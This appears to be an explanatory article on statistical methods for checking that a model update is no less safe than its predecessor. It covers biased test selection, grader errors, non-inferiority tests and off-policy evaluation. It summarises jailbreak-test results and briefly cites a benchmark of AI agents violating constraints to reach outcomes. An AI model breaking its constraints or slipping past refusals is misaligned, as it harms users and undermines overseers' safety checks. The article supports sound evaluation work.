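The test set is also narrow. Its 68 questions come from 50 scenarios at one centre, and the same experts shaped both the questions and the agent's initial policy. Target and held-out cases never overlapped, but regression cases could return in later rounds, and reusing them gradually makes them less useful as a test.

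### Testing on the incumbent's failures

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate are identical, and each fails at random on 2 per cent of prompts. The evaluators run the incumbent on 10,000 prompts, store the 200 or so where it fails, and use those as the test set. The candidate fails on about 4 of the 200, so it appears to have fixed 196 problems. If the evaluators re-run the incumbent on the same 200 prompts, it also fails on about 4, and the apparent improvement disappears.

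Re-running the incumbent doesn't help if each policy's failures are fixed to particular prompts. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each fail on 200 prompts, 50 of which are the same. On a test set made up of the incumbent's 200 failures, the candidate appears to cut failures from 200 to 50 however often the incumbent runs, because the 150 failures it introduced are on prompts outside the test set.

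| Number of failures | On the 200 stored prompts | On the other 9,800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures: incumbent, first run | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Random failures: incumbent, re-run | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Random failures: candidate | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Fixed failures: incumbent, any run | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Fixed failures: candidate, any run | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Most real policies fall between these extremes. Let p_old(x) and p_new(x) be the chances that the incumbent and the candidate fail on prompt x. If one incumbent failure is enough to put a prompt in the test, prompts enter in proportion to p_old(x). On fresh runs, the expected failure rates on the test are then

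incumbent: mean(p_old²) / mean(p_old)

candidate: mean(p_old × p_new) / mean(p_old),

where the means are over all the original prompts. If p_old is the same for every prompt, each rate equals that policy's true overall rate, and re-running the incumbent removes the bias completely. If p_old varies, some bias can remain. When the two policies have the same overall failure rate and the same mean square, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the candidate's rate on the test can't be higher than the incumbent's. The two are equal only if both policies have the same chance of failing on every prompt. An equally unsafe candidate will therefore look as safe as the incumbent or safer.

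The regression pool has the opposite bias, because it contains only prompts that the incumbent passed. In the random example, the candidate would fail about 196 of those 9,800 prompts, cancelling the 196 apparent fixes. But evaluators rarely keep the two pools in their original proportions. If they kept all 200 failures and only 200 of the successes, a candidate identical to the incumbent would show 196 fixes and 4 breaks. Evaluators should report the pools separately and re-run the incumbent on both. In REPORT-OPS, the "no update" row serves this purpose. Only 2.56 per cent of the failing target cases passed without a change, so chance explains little of the 91.17 per cent that the local changes fixed.

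To remove the bias from fixed failures, evaluators have to treat both policies the same way when choosing cases. They can run both policies on all 10,000 prompts and keep every prompt where either one failed. In the fixed example, this gives 350 prompts, with 200 failures for each policy. Or they can choose prompts by a rule that ignores both policies' results, such as taking a random sample of past conversations. A random sample also gives realistic failure rates but needs far more prompts to catch rare failures.

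Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured a similar bias in programming tests limited to tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solve. With eight models on the panel, a member scored 4.07 points lower on the selected tasks than it would have if an outside model had replaced it on the panel. With 96 models, the penalty was 0.39 points. A test built only from the incumbent's failures amounts to using a panel of one, so the penalty is probably larger.

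Li also scored the models on their answers to a second version of the prompts, which was not used in the selection. About a third of the penalty remained. This suggests that fresh runs would remove only part of the bias. The one-third figure is only a rough estimate for fresh runs, because changing the prompt format is not the same as running the same prompt again.

A candidate trained from the incumbent will usually inherit some of its failures, so the two policies' failures overlap more and the bias is smaller. Li summarises earlier work by Phang and colleagues, who found that a model ranked lower when its own base model was used to select the test items.

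### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and jailbreak tests

OpenAI scores ChatGPT updates by category on its Production Benchmarks, a set of long, multilingual conversations it introduced when models had almost stopped failing its older tests. OpenAI says it built the set around cases its existing models handled poorly. The scores can therefore show whether a newer model has fixed known weaknesses, but not whether it fails less often overall.

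For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, it created new tests for mental health and emotional reliance, then ran the August version on them. These two categories showed by far the largest gains. Chance alone can't explain the gains, because a model with only occasional random failures would have scored much higher on the re-run than the August version's 0.273 and 0.507. But the scores don't show whether the October version fails on other conversations that the August version handled well.

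Unusually large gains in the new categories could come from a test selected for the August version's failures or from a successful update, since OpenAI had aimed the update at conversations with people in distress. Running both versions on a random sample of conversations about distress would help to separate the two explanations.

A test built from one model's failures becomes fairer as it ages. If OpenAI has since retired that model and is comparing two later ones, it didn't choose the cases based on the failures of either. OpenAI may still have trained either model to fix those failures, so the test can become too easy to show a difference between them.

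Williams and colleagues checked whether these tests correctly predicted if each of nine categories of disallowed content would get better or worse in live use after each of three successive updates. Where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests got the direction right in 7 of 13 cases, and replaying a random sample of past conversations got it right in 12. Over all 27 comparisons, the tests were right in 16 and replaying conversations was right in 20.

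Only one of the tests' six large misses favoured the newer model, though selecting cases that older models had failed would predict that all six did. Three were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not register any change. In two others, the tests showed violent wrongdoing getting worse when it became less common in live use. The miss that favoured the newer model was on sexual content. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, unsafe responses fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent on the test, while the live rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Live rates also depend on what users ask, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of selection, but they show that a score on hard cases is weak evidence of whether unsafe responses have become more or less common in ordinary use.

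The jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra have a more obvious bias. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI generated a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cybersecurity, using attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected to have lower refusal rates. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

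Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Astra's high refusal rates are therefore evidence that its refusals generalize beyond the attackers used in training. But the held-out attacker was also targeting earlier models, so the results don't show how often an attacker targeting Astra would succeed.

OpenAI's multi-turn test is fairer in this respect, because its attackers adapt to each model's replies. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, against attackers quite different from those in its training. However, each model receives different prompts, so evaluators can compare success rates for the same number of attempts but can't check for regressions case by case.

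Another jailbreak test comes closer to using failures from both policies. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. If "all" included the new models, then at least one model, old or new, had sometimes failed each remaining example. GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on this test. OpenAI investigated and found that some of the errors were grading mistakes.

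### Errors by the grader

Suppose the incumbent and the candidate are equally safe on each of 10,000 prompts, and the grader misjudges 2 per cent of responses at random. A false regression appears when the grader marks the incumbent's response safe and the candidate's unsafe. This happens if it misjudges only the candidate's response when both are safe, or only the incumbent's when both are unsafe. The chance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 in either case, so the evaluators should expect 196 false regressions and, by the same calculation, 196 false fixes. The two cancel in the total, but a case-by-case check would reject the candidate. With 100 prompts, an equally safe candidate would still have an 86 per cent chance of showing at least one false regression.

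Now suppose the candidate breaks 50 of the 10,000 prompts and fixes none. The grader would report about 243 regressions, including 48 of the 50 real ones. The other four fifths of the reported regressions would be false, and nobody could tell which without looking at the responses.

Evaluators who check only the apparent regressions by hand introduce a new bias in the candidate's favour. In this example they would dismiss the 195 false regressions and keep the 48 real ones, but the 195 false fixes would still count as improvements. A candidate that is worse by 50 prompts would appear better by 147. Reviewers should therefore recheck fixes as carefully as regressions, without knowing which policy wrote which response. They should also recheck a sample of the cases where the grader passed both policies, since some of these will be real regressions.

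OpenAI investigated GPT-5.2's lower score on a jailbreak test and found that grader errors caused part of the drop. The rest appeared to be a real regression on requests for help with illicit activity. On a test of images related to self-harm, reviewers checked the failures by hand and found that the grader had marked acceptable responses as unsafe.

Test cases can also be faulty. GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed more likely than earlier models to invent answers about missing images, but this was partly because some prompts told it to output only a whole number, so it could not say that the image was missing without breaking that instruction.

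A second grader gives a rough idea of the error rate. The two judges in REPORT-OPS agreed on more than 96 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions, although their scores differed by about ten points on average. When two graders disagree on whether a report passes, one must be wrong, so if they disagree on 4 per cent of reports, their average error rate is at least 2 per cent. It is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake.

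Shared or repeated grading mistakes are harder to detect than random ones. If a grader accepts any harmful answer that comes with a warning, and the candidate has learned to add warnings, the grader will miss every regression of that kind. More runs won't help, because the grader will make the same mistake each time.

A 2 per cent error rate is also far too high for rare failures. If 10 in 100,000 responses are unsafe, a grader that wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe responses will raise about 2,000 false alarms. OpenAI's grader must do much better than that on ordinary conversations, because OpenAI forecast that it would flag only 8.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.6 Sol responses for harassment. Even if every flag were wrong, that would be fewer than one false alarm per 11,000 responses. The forecast doesn't show how many unsafe responses the grader misses, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be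 imprecise for rare behaviours.

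## Computing the check when outcomes are noisy

When every score is fixed, a dominance check needs only counting. In practice, a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, graders make mistakes, and a different sample of prompts would give different totals, so evaluators need statistical tests. A poorly chosen test can lead them to accept a policy that is worse than the deployed one or reject one that is just as good.

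### Counting fixes and breaks

The invented chatbot test of 1,000 harmful prompts gives this two-by-two table.

| | Candidate safe | Candidate unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent safe | 870 | 20 (breaks) |
| Incumbent unsafe | 64 (fixes) | 46 |

The negative flip rate is the share of test cases that break. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it for N cases as

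NFR = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[incumbent right on xᵢ and candidate wrong on xᵢ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Here the rate is 20/1,000, or 2.0 per cent. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which would give 20/890, or 2.2 per cent. The two figures are much further apart when the old model is often wrong, so a reported rate means little without its denominator.

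If outcomes never varied and only these 1,000 prompts mattered, the 20 breaks would be enough to decide the case-by-case check. Usually the prompts are a sample, and evaluators want to know which policy is safer on the wider set they came from. The exact sign test uses only the 84 prompts where the two policies' verdicts differ, because the other 916 are not evidence that either policy is safer.

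If the two policies were equally safe overall, each change would be as likely to be a break as a fix. The chance of 64 or more fixes in 84 changes would then be less than one in a million, so the candidate is almost certainly safer in total. On the self-harm prompts alone, there were 4 fixes and 10 breaks. If breaks and fixes were equally likely there, the chance of 10 or more breaks in 14 changes would be 1,471/16,384, or 9.0 per cent, so the evidence of harm does not meet the usual 5 per cent standard.

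A good result on the sign test supports only a claim about the total, because fixes can offset breaks. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), which trains a small model on tasks it proposes itself, therefore combines the test with other checks. A new version must pass a one-sided sign test at the 5 per cent level. Its accuracy also must not drop by more than 5 points on any earlier release's held-out tests, or by more than 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. A check that nobody ran counts as failed. The sign test counts a family of related items once, because variants of the same task are not independent.

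### Negative flips when the average improves

Early studies of negative flips used image classifiers. When Yan and Xiong's team replaced the network ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, the error rate fell from 30.24 to 25.85 per cent. But 4.89 per cent of all images were negative flips, which the old network had got right and the new one got wrong. The new network must have corrected the old one's errors on about 9.3 per cent of images to produce the net gain. Flips also occurred without any improvement in accuracy. Two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3 per cent accurate, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of images.

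Yan and colleagues reduced flips by training the new network to imitate the old one, with extra weight on images the old one had classified correctly. For the change to ResNet-50, this cut the flip rate to 2.90 per cent but raised the new network's error rate slightly, to 26.32 per cent.

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in language models adapted to particular tasks. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 24.45 to 33.09 per cent, but 8.49 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong (the negative flip rate). On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, accuracy barely changed, from 72.74 to 72.91 per cent, but the negative flip rate was 10.27 per cent. Average accuracy can therefore stay almost the same while thousands of answers change. Extra training against flips cut the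 HellaSwag rate by about 40 per cent and also raised accuracy to 79.53 per cent, so reducing flips need not lower accuracy.

Sheng and Lu also measured a more recent update, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, which came out in April 2025. On 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but 365 answers changed from right to wrong (12.2 per cent of all the questions, or 29.3 per cent of those the old model had answered correctly). The new model must also have corrected about 428 answers, so roughly one answer in four changed between right and wrong. Changes from right to wrong were much rarer on GSM8K, at 31 in 1,319 problems.

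*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine pairs of older and newer models as agents on the same scenarios. The newer model had a lower main violation rate in five pairs and a higher one in four. Four of the nine changes were within sampling noise, and the clearest regressions were in the Grok and GPT pairs. Because these rates are aggregated across scenarios, we can't tell from them how many individual scenarios got worse in the five pairs that improved.

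Graders have negative flips too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Newer versions got some judgements wrong that older versions had got right, and for nearly all model families this happened more often with a detailed rubric than with a simpler prompt. Both policies therefore need to be graded by the same version of the grader, with the same instructions.

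### Cases with several runs

All these flip counts come from one answer per model. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports results from asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, with some randomness in the answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, a small net gain that came from reliable improvement on 306 questions and reliable decline on 254. Among the questions that changed, the median shift was nine runs in ten, so most of these changes were too large to be chance.

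For an update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, Cacioli compared the ten-run results with a single deterministic answer per question. The single answers showed 329 changes, 83 of which the ten-run method did not confirm. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 changes that the ten-run method found. For example, a drop from nine correct runs in ten to six might not change a model's most likely answer.

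Cacioli calls a change reliable if

|share correct after − share correct before| / standard error > 1.96,

and uses one standard error for every question in a pair of models. Most questions are always right or always wrong, so this common standard error is small. In the Llama comparison, a change of two runs in ten was enough. But if a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, two batches of ten runs will differ by at least two about half the time, even if nothing has changed. The threshold is therefore too lenient for such questions, and the counts of missed and false changes are only approximate. When Cacioli let the standard error vary with difficulty, the method found even more reliable changes, so the mixture of gains and losses does not seem to depend on the common threshold.

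In a safety check, evaluators can avoid this problem by estimating each case's noise from its own runs. Few can do enough runs to test thousands of cases separately, so they usually test rates by category.

### Testing for "no worse"

Let p_old and p_new be the true unsafe rates in a category, and let d = p_new − p_old. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the candidate is unacceptable, with d at least as large as the margin m. The candidate passes only if the data are strong evidence against that assumption. If both policies ran on the same n cases, the estimated difference and its standard error are

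d̂ = (breaks − fixes) / n

SE = √( [(breaks + fixes)/n − d̂²] / n ).

The candidate passes at the one-sided 5 per cent level if d̂ + 1.645 × SE ≤ m. The left-hand side is an upper confidence limit, so the candidate passes only if even a pessimistic estimate of the harm is within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, the chatbot candidate passes on fraud and violence. On self-harm, unsafe responses rose by 3 points with a standard error of 1.9, so the upper limit is 6.1 points and the candidate fails.

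When evaluators set the margin, they should compare it with the incumbent's failure rate. If the incumbent is unsafe on 5 per cent of cases, a margin of 2 points allows the candidate to be unsafe on almost 7 per cent, a 40 per cent increase in failures. That margin would be too wide for a category where failures do grave harm.

A common alternative is to reject the candidate only if the increase in failures is statistically significant. This shifts the burden of proof to the evaluators, who have to show that the candidate is worse, so a small or noisy test helps it pass. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two approaches, along with a third that ignores uncertainty. The simulated candidate was clearly better in every category except one, where it was 0.2 points worse than the margin allowed. Each category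 had 512 cases. The table gives a simplified form of each rule and the share of trials in which it released this candidate.

| Rule | Passes if | 1 category | 8 categories | 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected harm | d̂ − z × SE ≤ m | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Point estimate | d̂ ≤ m | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority | d̂ + z × SE ≤ m | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The first rule gets worse as categories are added because it corrects for the number of tests. The correction reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of harm in each category, which makes a real regression easier to miss.

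The 99.7 per cent figure may sound more alarming than it is, because the candidate is only 0.2 points over the margin. But the no-detected-harm rule can also let through large regressions when the test is small. Zhang and colleagues calculate an example with a true loss of 0.20, a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. The no-detected-harm rule releases this candidate 56 per cent of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

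### "Not statistically significant"

In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that the model generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that combine text with images, and that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant". This wording causes confusion because it means only that random variation could plausibly explain the lower score, so Astra may still be worse on hateful images.

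The same could be said of the chatbot's self-harm results. Ten breaks against four fixes is not significant at the 5 per cent level, but the data are compatible with anything from no increase in unsafe responses to an increase of 6 percentage points. The increase would be highly significant if the same proportions held across ten times as many prompts, while almost no realistic regression would reach significance with only a few dozen.

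To support "no worse" on hateful images, OpenAI would need a margin and a confidence interval for the difference between the two models. If the upper limit for the increase in unsafe responses were below the margin, Astra would pass, even if its measured score were slightly lower. If the limit were above the margin, the result would be inconclusive, and a non-inferiority gate would block the model unless more testing brought the limit below the margin.

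*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) distinguishes equivalence from the absence of a detectable effect. For one experiment, it set 2 points in advance as the smallest difference that mattered, and called two methods equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lay between −2 and +2 points. In another experiment, which had no preset margin, an interval that included zero counted only as no detectable effect.

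### Requiring every category to pass

If a candidate must be no worse in every category, it has to pass a separate non-inferiority test in each. These tests need no correction for multiple testing. With ten categories, for example, each test can still use a 5 per cent level rather than 0.5 per cent.

Suppose the candidate is unacceptable in at least one category, say self-harm. It has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the self-harm test. To pass overall, it must pass that test and all the others, so its chance of passing overall is also at most 5 per cent, however many categories there are and however closely their results are related.

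Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The candidate is unacceptable if it is worse in any category (the union), and it passes only if it passes the test in every category (the intersection). Roger Berger set out the method in 1982 for deciding whether to accept goods that must meet several standards at once. Zhang and colleagues also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidance on clinical trials with several endpoints, which distinguishes having to succeed on all of them from picking out one success.

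In a simulation with 32 categories, the uncorrected test wrongly released the candidate 2.6 per cent of the time, already below the 5 per cent target. Dividing the significance level by 32 reduced this rate to 0.05 per cent, but would also have rejected more good candidates.

Even without a correction, each extra category makes a good candidate less likely to pass, just as each extra measure does.

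### Ten categories, two equally safe policies

Suppose an evaluator tests ten independent categories with 500 cases in each. Both policies have a true safety rate of 95 per cent in every category, the margin is 2 percentage points, and each test is one-sided at the 5 per cent level. The candidate should pass, since it is no worse in any category.

First, suppose each policy runs on its own sample of 500 cases per category. The variance of a safe-or-unsafe verdict is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

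√(2 × 0.0475 / 500) = 0.0138, or 1.38 points.

The candidate passes if d̂ + 1.645 × 1.38 ≤ 2, which means d̂ ≤ −0.27. An equally safe candidate therefore has to look at least 0.27 points safer than the incumbent. Since d̂ varies around zero with a standard error of 1.38, it passes with probability Φ(−0.27/1.38), or about 42 per cent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance of passing all ten categories is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.02 per cent.

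Now suppose both policies run on the same 500 cases in each category and disagree on 2 per cent of them, with equal chances of a fix and a break. They fail together on 4 per cent of cases, and each fails alone on 1 per cent. Only the disagreements add noise to the difference, so the standard error is

√(0.02 / 500) = 0.0063, or 0.63 points.

The candidate now passes a category if d̂ ≤ 2 − 1.645 × 0.63 = 0.96, so it can measure almost a point worse and still pass. If the true difference is zero, its chance of passing is Φ(0.96/0.63) = Φ(1.52), or about 94 per cent, for each category and about 51 per cent for all ten.

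| | Separate samples | Same cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.38 points | 0.63 points |
| Highest d̂ that passes | −0.27 points | +0.96 points |
| Chance of passing one category | 42% | 94% |
| Chance of passing all ten | 0.02% | 51% |

The normal approximation is slightly optimistic when there are only about ten disagreements per category. Applying the same rule to the possible counts of fixes and breaks gives about 93 per cent for one category and 47 per cent for all ten categories.

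An evaluator who tests the two policies on separate samples needs 4.75 times as many cases per policy (0.095/0.02) to match the precision of the paired test. An equally safe candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing all ten categories if the evaluator uses about 780 paired cases per category, or about 3,700 cases per policy in each category with separate samples.

The gain from pairing comes from overlap between the policies' failures. In general,

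variance of (new − old) = variance of new + variance of old − 2 × covariance.

If the two policies' failures were independent, the policies would disagree on 9.5 per cent of cases, the covariance would be zero, and pairing would not help. A lightly retrained model usually shares many failures with its predecessor, but Sheng and Lu's results show that a new model generation can change far more than 2 per cent of verdicts.

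Grading errors can cancel much of the gain. If the grader independently misjudges 2 per cent of responses, the share of cases where the two policies get different verdicts rises from 2 to about 5.8 per cent. The candidate's chance of passing one category then falls from 94 to about 59 per cent, and its chance of passing all ten to about 0.5 per cent. Better grading may therefore be a cheaper way to reduce the noise than adding prompts.

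A test also provides less information when its cases are related. Suppose the 500 prompts come from 50 templates with ten variants each, and the differences between the policies have a correlation of 0.2 within a template. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 180 independent ones. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a paired non-inferiority test for clustered data. A simpler option is to resample whole templates when estimating the standard error.

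The choice of statistical method matters too. Zhang and colleagues tried to certify small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 certification cases per digit and a margin of 3 points. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a valid limit for any bounded score without assuming a particular distribution. For paired scores between 0 and 1, it requires

average gain − √(2 ln(1/α) / n) ≥ −m.

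With 36 cases and α = 0.05, the square root is 0.41, so a new network would have to score about 38 points higher than the old one on every digit. The old network was already about 95 per cent accurate, so no network could pass. The procedure kept the old network in every run, including those in a second experiment where further training had raised average accuracy. This protected against regressions but did not show whether the new networks were better.

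### Showing that the candidate is better somewhere

Strict dominance also requires an improvement on at least one item, and this part of the check does need a correction for multiple testing. Suppose the candidate is as safe as the incumbent in all ten categories, and the evaluators test each category for improvement at the 5 per cent level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false improvement is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The non-inferiority tests do not solve this problem, because with enough data an equally safe candidate will pass all of them.

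The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the level by the number of categories. For ten categories, the complete rule is:

- the candidate passes a non-inferiority test at the 5 per cent level in every category, and
- it passes a test for improvement at the 0.5 per cent level in at least one.

The chance of a false pass is still at most 5 per cent. A candidate must meet both conditions to pass, so the two error rates are not added together. The first condition limits the error if the candidate is unacceptable in some category, and the second limits it if the candidate is acceptable in every category but better in none.

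Because the margins allow small losses, this rule does not establish strict dominance. Evaluators still need a separate test of the total to rule out an overall loss.

If an update has a specific purpose, the evaluators can name one target category in advance and test for improvement only there, at the full 5 per cent level. For an update meant to reduce fraud, the chatbot's 32 fixes and 2 breaks in that category would be ample evidence of improvement. Choosing fraud after seeing that it had improved most would bring back the original problem of multiple comparisons.

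Testing several candidates on the same data also requires a correction. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the margin allowed, and released any that passed an uncorrected 5 per cent test. At least one was released in 97.5 per cent of trials. Dividing the significance level by 100 reduced this to 3.0 per cent. Evaluators can avoid the need for this correction by choosing one candidate on development data and testing only that one on fresh cases.

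### Testing the whole distribution of losses

If losses vary in severity, evaluators may want to test stochastic dominance, which compares the policies' losses from the worst to the mildest. An exact test is difficult because the candidate's losses must be no higher than the deployed policy's at every quantile. Even if the candidate dominates, its measured losses may be slightly higher at a few quantiles by chance. The extreme tail, where the comparison matters most, also contains very few cases.

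Nitsure and colleagues therefore use their violation ratio to test for approximate dominance. For two policies tested on the same n cases, the procedure works as follows.

1. Sort each policy's losses from worst to mildest. For second-order dominance, replace them with running totals that start from the worst loss.
2. At each position, subtract the incumbent's value from the candidate's. Divide the sum of the squared positive differences by the sum of all the squared differences. This gives the violation ratio, ε̂.
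3. Draw n cases at random with replacement and recompute the ratio. Repeat this many times (Nitsure and colleagues use 1,000) and take the standard deviation, s, of the results.
4. Accept approximate dominance at the 5 per cent level if ε̂ + 1.645 × s ≤ ε₀, where ε₀ is a threshold set in advance.

In step 3, each draw should take both policies' losses on the same case. The paper's basic formula assumes independent samples and adds the two policies' variances, but scores on shared cases need a joint variance, according to a remark in its appendix. The printed algorithm divides the resampled standard deviation by √n, which is correct only if the ratios have first been multiplied by √n. Otherwise, the test greatly understates the uncertainty.

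The threshold ε₀ determines how far the candidate may fall short of dominance. Nitsure and colleagues try 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. They also propose a relative test that needs no threshold and is useful for ranking many models. With only two models, however, this test is equivalent to setting ε₀ at 0.5. It is then too weak for a dominance check, because it only identifies which policy comes closer to dominating the other.

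Even a much stricter threshold can miss a dangerous tail. Suppose the incumbent has a loss of 2 on 99 per cent of cases and 5 on the rest, and the candidate has losses of 1 and 10 on the same shares. The first-order violation ratio is

(0.01 × 5²) / (0.01 × 5² + 0.99 × 1²) = 0.20,

so with enough data the candidate would pass at a threshold of 0.25, although its worst losses are twice as high. The second-order ratio is only about 0.0002, because small gains on the common cases accumulate in the running totals and swamp the harm in the tail. Exact second-order dominance would reject this candidate because its worst loss is higher. The approximate version gives up much of the protection against rare disasters that makes stochastic dominance attractive for safety.

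The ratio also has no margin for differences too small to matter. If two policies are nearly identical, both sums in step 2 are close to zero and their ratio is mostly noise, so a harmless update may fail the test. The theory behind the test assumes continuous scores, but many graders give whole numbers.

If losses are whole numbers from 0 to 10, first-order dominance requires only ten comparisons, one for the share of cases with a loss of at least 1, one for at least 2, and so on up to 10. Evaluators can run a non-inferiority test on each share and require the candidate to pass all ten, with no correction for the number of tests. Because each share has its own test, they can also set a smaller margin for severe losses. A margin of 2 percentage points might be acceptable for minor losses, but for severe crashes it would allow almost two more in every hundred cases.

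## Checking a candidate from the incumbent's records alone

Sometimes evaluators can't run the candidate. A bad rule for dosing an anaesthetic could injure patients, and a new way of managing crops may take years to show results. If there are records of what the incumbent did and what happened next, evaluators can use them to estimate how the candidate would have done. They can then require strong evidence that it would have beaten the incumbent, or let it depart from the incumbent only in situations with plenty of records.

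These methods come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards. A state is the information a policy has when it decides, such as a user's request and the conversation so far. An action is what the policy does, such as answering the request or passing it to a person. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with each successive reward multiplied by another factor of γ, slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A higher return is better, unlike a higher loss. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards.

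### Reweighting the records

Suppose a support chatbot escalates a random 10 per cent of requests to a person and answers the rest. The candidate would escalate 30 per cent. In the incumbent's 10,000 records, 20 of the 1,000 escalations and 450 of the 9,000 answers ended badly, so its failure rate is 4.7 per cent. We can estimate the candidate's rate by importance weighting, in three steps.

1. For each record, divide the candidate's probability of taking the recorded action by the incumbent's. An escalation gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and an answer gets 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.
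2. Multiply each bad outcome by its weight. The 20 bad escalations count as 60, and the 450 bad answers count as 350.
3. Divide the total by the number of records. This gives 410/10,000, or 4.1 per cent.

The result is what we would expect from 3,000 escalations and 7,000 answers with the same failure rates as before. It depends on the assumption that the incumbent escalated at random. If staff had chosen the riskiest requests, and the records did not show how they chose, the escalated requests would differ from the others and the weighted estimate would be wrong.

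Large weights make the estimate less certain. If the incumbent had escalated only 1 request in 1,000, there would be about ten escalations in the records, each with a weight of 300. A single bad outcome among them would raise the estimated failure rate by 3 percentage points.

The problem gets worse when an episode contains several decisions, because its weight is the product of the weights for each one. With the original 10 per cent escalation rate, an episode of ten escalations would have a weight of 59,049, and one of ten answers would have a weight of 0.08. Dividing the number of records by the average squared weight is a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size. For single decisions, the average squared weight is 1.44, so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 6,900. This falls to about 250 for episodes of ten decisions and about six for episodes of twenty.

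*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how much large importance weights can loosen a confidence bound. The test used 100,000 episodes of mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The true return had to lie between 0 and 1, and the average weighted return was 0.191. But the largest weighted return in the data was about 316, and the largest possible one was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest possible value, gave a 95 per cent lower bound of −5,831,000. A bound that also used the variance gave −129,703, and one that depended on the largest observed value gave 0.055.

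Their own method gave a lower bound of 0.154. It caps every weighted return at a threshold, about 100 here. Capping never raises the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the records and computed the bound from the rest.

Reweighting the records can't correct for actions that the incumbent never took. Suppose the candidate would block 30 per cent of requests, escalate 10 per cent and answer 60 per cent, and the incumbent never blocked any. The weighted records then represent only 70 per cent of the candidate's decisions. If evaluators count bad outcomes, they get a failure rate of 3.2 per cent, but only by assuming that every blocked request ends well. If they instead use returns that can't fall below zero, the missing decisions count as zero, the worst possible result. Thomas and colleagues use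 returns of this kind, so their lower bound remains valid. Evaluators can also detect missing actions by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 and here is 0.7.

A learned model will still produce an estimate for an action with few or no records, but it may have to extrapolate. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) notes that extrapolation errors can spread during learning, because the estimate for one state feeds into the estimates for others.

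### Deploying only above a lower bound

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), turns the lower bound into a gate. The procedure is as follows.

1. Set aside a fifth of the records for choosing a candidate, and keep the rest for testing it.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return, for example at the 95 per cent level.
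4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the incumbent's return. Otherwise, keep the incumbent.

This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, and splitting the records ensures that it uses fresh data.

The amount of data required depends on the type of bound. The capped bound makes no assumption about the distribution of weighted returns. In mountain car, it first allowed an improvement with 900 episodes, or 400 when the search also limited how far the candidate could move from the incumbent. A bootstrap bound, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the records, needed as few as 50 episodes. It is only approximate, so its error rate can exceed the chosen level, which was 5 per cent in the experiments. The share of policies wrongly accepted was below 0.6 per cent in mountain car with every type of bound, and zero in a grid task and a simulation of online advertising.

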